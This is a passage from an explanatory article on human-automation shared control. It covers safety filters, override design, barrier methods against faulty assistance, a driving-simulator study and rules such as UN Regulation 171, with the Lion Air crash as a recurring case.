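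### What a limit on the automation costs

Matni and Oishi treated the operator as an opponent with limited inputs and calculated whether the automation could keep the machine safe. The limit on stabiliser movement reverses these roles. With faulty automation as the opponent, the same calculation can show whether the operator could keep the machine safe.

In the double integrator example, the operator and the automation can each accelerate the object by up to 3 m/s². The designer can lower the automation's maximum, and the table shows the percentage of the constraint set from which the object then stays within its limits.

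| Automation's maximum | Automation works, operator does nothing | Automation pushes the wrong way, operator brakes fully |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s² | 86% | Practically zero |
| 2 m/s² | 79% | 60% |
| 1 m/s² | 60% | 79% |
| None | Practically zero | 86% |

Lowering the maximum from 3 to 2 m/s² reduces protection for an inattentive operator by seven percentage points, but gives an attentive one a chance to survive a fault in most states. This is a good trade in this example, but the last column is calculated for an operator who recognises the fault at once and responds perfectly, whereas the Lion Air crew first had to find out what was wrong.

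### When a fault loosens its own limits

A designer can let the automation's share of control vary with the operator's workload, trust or agreement instead of using a fixed limit. In their September 2026 paper, Uzun and Yildiz point out a weakness in this approach, which they call safety drift. Assistance affects the operator's workload, so faulty assistance can change the measurement that is supposed to restrain it.

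Suppose the software lets workload rise 20% above its present level. A fault that raises workload from 10 to 12 then also raises the limit from 12 to 14.4, so the fault can increase workload further without exceeding the limit. If the software instead bases the limit on a simulated pilot flying without assistance, whose workload is still 10, the limit stays at 12.

That is the proposed remedy. When the assistance starts, the software also starts a simulation of the same pilot and aircraft without it. The pilot's workload is

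w = y² + (y′)²

where y is the pilot's command and y′ is how fast it changes. The software computes upper and lower workload limits from the simulation alone. A third barrier keeps the real aircraft close to the simulated one by limiting a weighted measure of the difference between their states. With the assistance off, that measure cannot grow, because the model assumes that the pilot can stabilise the aircraft alone. Switching off therefore satisfies all three barriers.

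Uzun and Yildiz tested the method on a simulated F-16 whose pilot had to follow a changing pitch angle. The assistance was a copy of the pilot model, and they made it fail in four ways. The table compares the average tracking error with that of the simulated pilot alone.

| Assistance | Error without the barriers | Error with the barriers | Time the barriers changed the assistance |
|---|---|---|---|
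| Working normally | 30% lower | 13% lower | 58% |
| Drifts steadily in one direction | 14% higher | 1% higher | 100% |
| Freezes at one value | 8% higher | About the same | 100% |
| Acts in the opposite direction | 62% higher | 11% higher | 67% |
| Acts 35 times too strongly | 77% higher | 13% lower | 97% |

The barriers contained every fault. The researchers' earlier method took its limits from the real flight, so under the drifting fault the limits moved with the fault and let the growing command through. The new method reduced that command almost to zero, but when the assistance worked properly, it also removed more than half of the benefit. The researchers defend keeping workload near its unassisted level because a pilot with too little to do can lose track of the situation.

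The study used no human pilots, only a simulated one that follows a short linear equation and never becomes startled, tired or confused. The software also needs the pilot's intended pitch angle as an input, which it would have to infer in a real aircraft. A gust would move the real aircraft but not the simulated one, and the method could wrongly attribute the difference to the assistance.

A more basic limitation is that the method treats the unassisted pilot as the standard. If the pilot flies toward a mountain, the simulated aircraft does too, and the barriers would restrain automation that tried to turn away. The method protects a competent pilot from faulty assistance. A safety filter covers the opposite case, where the automation works and the pilot is incompetent.

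### Eleven drivers and two kinds of fault

An experiment at the University of Michigan tested both kinds of failure with people. Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues (2020), in *Who's the Boss?*, had 11 people steer a simulated vehicle around obstacles at a fixed 10 m/s. Each run had ten obstacles, which appeared about four seconds ahead. Two were invisible to the driver and two others were undetectable by the automation. The drivers knew this, but not which obstacles were affected. They drove three runs with each of three schemes:

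- Autopilot: the automation steered until the driver pressed a button to take over.
- Active safety: the driver steered until the automation predicted a collision and took over.
- Haptic shared control: both applied force to the steering wheel throughout, and the driver could overpower the automation.

| Obstacles hit | Autopilot | Active safety | Haptic shared control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible to both | 5 of 198 | 3 of 198 | 1 of 198 |
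| Invisible to the driver | 4 of 66 | 19 of 66 | 3 of 66 |
| Undetected by the automation | 1 of 66 | 0 of 66 | 2 of 66 |
| Total | 10 of 330 | 22 of 330 | 6 of 330 |

When working alone, the driver and the automation each hit every obstacle they could not detect. All three schemes prevented most of these collisions, but active safety did significantly worse than the others when the driver could not see the obstacle. Drivers often refused to let go of the wheel when the automation intervened, and some steered into an obstacle the automation was trying to avoid. With autopilot, drivers were slow to take over when the automation missed an obstacle, and they swerved further than with active safety.

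Drivers had the fewest collisions when they shared steering forces with the automation, but the overall difference between the schemes was not significant (p = 0.398). They also passed obstacles with significantly less unnecessary swerving, which is stronger evidence for sharing forces. Sharing control also created new errors. Neither the driver nor the automation hit a visible obstacle when steering alone, but they hit nine of 594 when they shared control.

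The experiment does not show whether guaranteed correction is better, because none of the schemes provided it. Even in active safety, the motor acted on a wheel that the driver was holding. Bhardwaj and colleagues note that steer-by-wire, which can turn the front wheels without moving the driver's hands, could give very different results. The simulator was also basic. Four in ten obstacles involved a fault, so participants, who could expect one every few seconds, were probably better prepared than drivers who have not seen one for a year.

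### Whether the person will use the authority

The Lion Air crew could have switched off the electric trim but did not. In their August 2026 proposal, *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, Banik and Hovakimyan account for how likely a person is to use an override. They assume that only one side controls the machine at a time. The automation can take control from the person only if both agree. When the automation has control, the person may take it back without being asked, but does so only with probability p.

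Let D be the expected saving if the person controls the machine instead of the automation, h the cost of the person's attention in taking over, and a the cost of the automation requesting a handover. Waiting for the person to step in is worthwhile only if pD is at least h. A requested handover always succeeds but costs an extra a, so waiting is the cheaper option only if (1 − p)D is no more than a. Both can be true only if

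p ≥ h/(h + a)

With h = 0.3 and a = 0.2, the threshold is 0.6. If the probability that the person will step in is below 0.6, the designer should not rely on an unprompted override and should consider an alert.

In a simulation of a quadrotor changing altitude, the method had an average cost of 40.5, compared with 43.2 for the simulated person alone and 45.6 for the automation alone. These are reductions of 6% and 11%, but the paper's conclusion gives 35% and 47%. A simple rule that called on the person whenever the error was large did worst, at 55.3, partly because it ignored the cost of switching.

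Banik and Hovakimyan chose the values of p by hand and did not test the method with real operators. Their cost functions measure tracking and effort, so the method divides control efficiently but does not guarantee safety. The lesson for safety filters is that designers should measure how often people use an override before relying on it as a safeguard.

### What the rules require

For cars, UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers systems that continuously assist with both steering and speed. It counts any use of the brake, accelerator, transmission or steering to intervene as a driver override, and requires the system to assist "without limiting the driver's ability to intervene at any given time". This comes close to guaranteeing that the driver can always switch the system off, except that the system must stop the car if the driver stops paying attention and ignores the warnings.

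The regulation leaves responsibility with the driver, even for manoeuvres that the system starts. In January 2026, a UN working party endorsed new rules that allow the system to carry out these manoeuvres without the driver's confirmation and allow hands-off driving on motorways. *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), by the European road safety group ETSC, objects that the driver remains fully responsible while becoming less able to intervene in time. Negotiators were still proposing amendments to the regulation in May 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules.

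It is reasonable to hold drivers responsible for assistance they can override in time, but this reasoning does not extend to a filter they cannot overpower. If the filter changes a right turn into a left turn and the car hits a cyclist, the driver neither chose the turn nor could have prevented it. The manufacturer chose the limit and the software that enforces it, so it is more responsible than the driver, whatever a court would decide under present law.

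Remote driving complicates both override and responsibility. The regulation's definition of an override assumes that the driver's input reaches the car, but a remote driver's command may arrive late or not at all. If the link fails while the automation is off, nobody controls the car. The vehicle therefore needs some automation that the remote driver cannot disable, at least to bring it to a stop. To assign responsibility, an investigator needs to know what the driver could see when they sent the command.

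US aircraft rules at the time of the Lion Air crash addressed override in terms of system failures. As KNKT summarises them, a crew had to be able to initially counteract a failed automatic system by moving the controls in the normal direction, without exceptional skill or strength. These requirements do not settle whether envelope protection that is working correctly may refuse a pilot's command. They also depend on what designers assume about pilots. KNKT criticises the safety analysis for relying on crews to correct failures while leaving human error out of the probabilities.

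### Choices a designer must state

The designer should first state whether the operator can overpower each limit and what evidence supports that choice. Firm limits suit cases where the operator is more likely than the automation to be wrong, and limits the operator can overpower suit the opposite cases. The designer should also describe the size of each intervention, the total effect of repeated interventions, and what happens when sensors disagree, since a firm limit is only as reliable as the measurement behind it.

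An override should use the movement an operator would make anyway, such as pressing the brake or pulling back on the column. The designer must specify how much force the override takes, how long it lasts and what lets the automation act again. If the automation resumes after five seconds, the operator may have to override it again. Operators also need to practise the override with the warnings and distractions that a real fault would produce.

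The machine should announce when it changes a command, which limit caused the change and whether the operator can cancel it. It should separately announce when its sensor readings conflict or when it has switched off, because both change what the operator has to do next.

For each intervention, the log should contain the operator's command, the automation's proposal and the command the machine applied, because the applied command alone doesn't show who chose it. The log should also contain the sensor readings, the value function and any attempt to override. Investigators could reconstruct the Lion Air flight because the recorder stored automatic and pilot trim separately.
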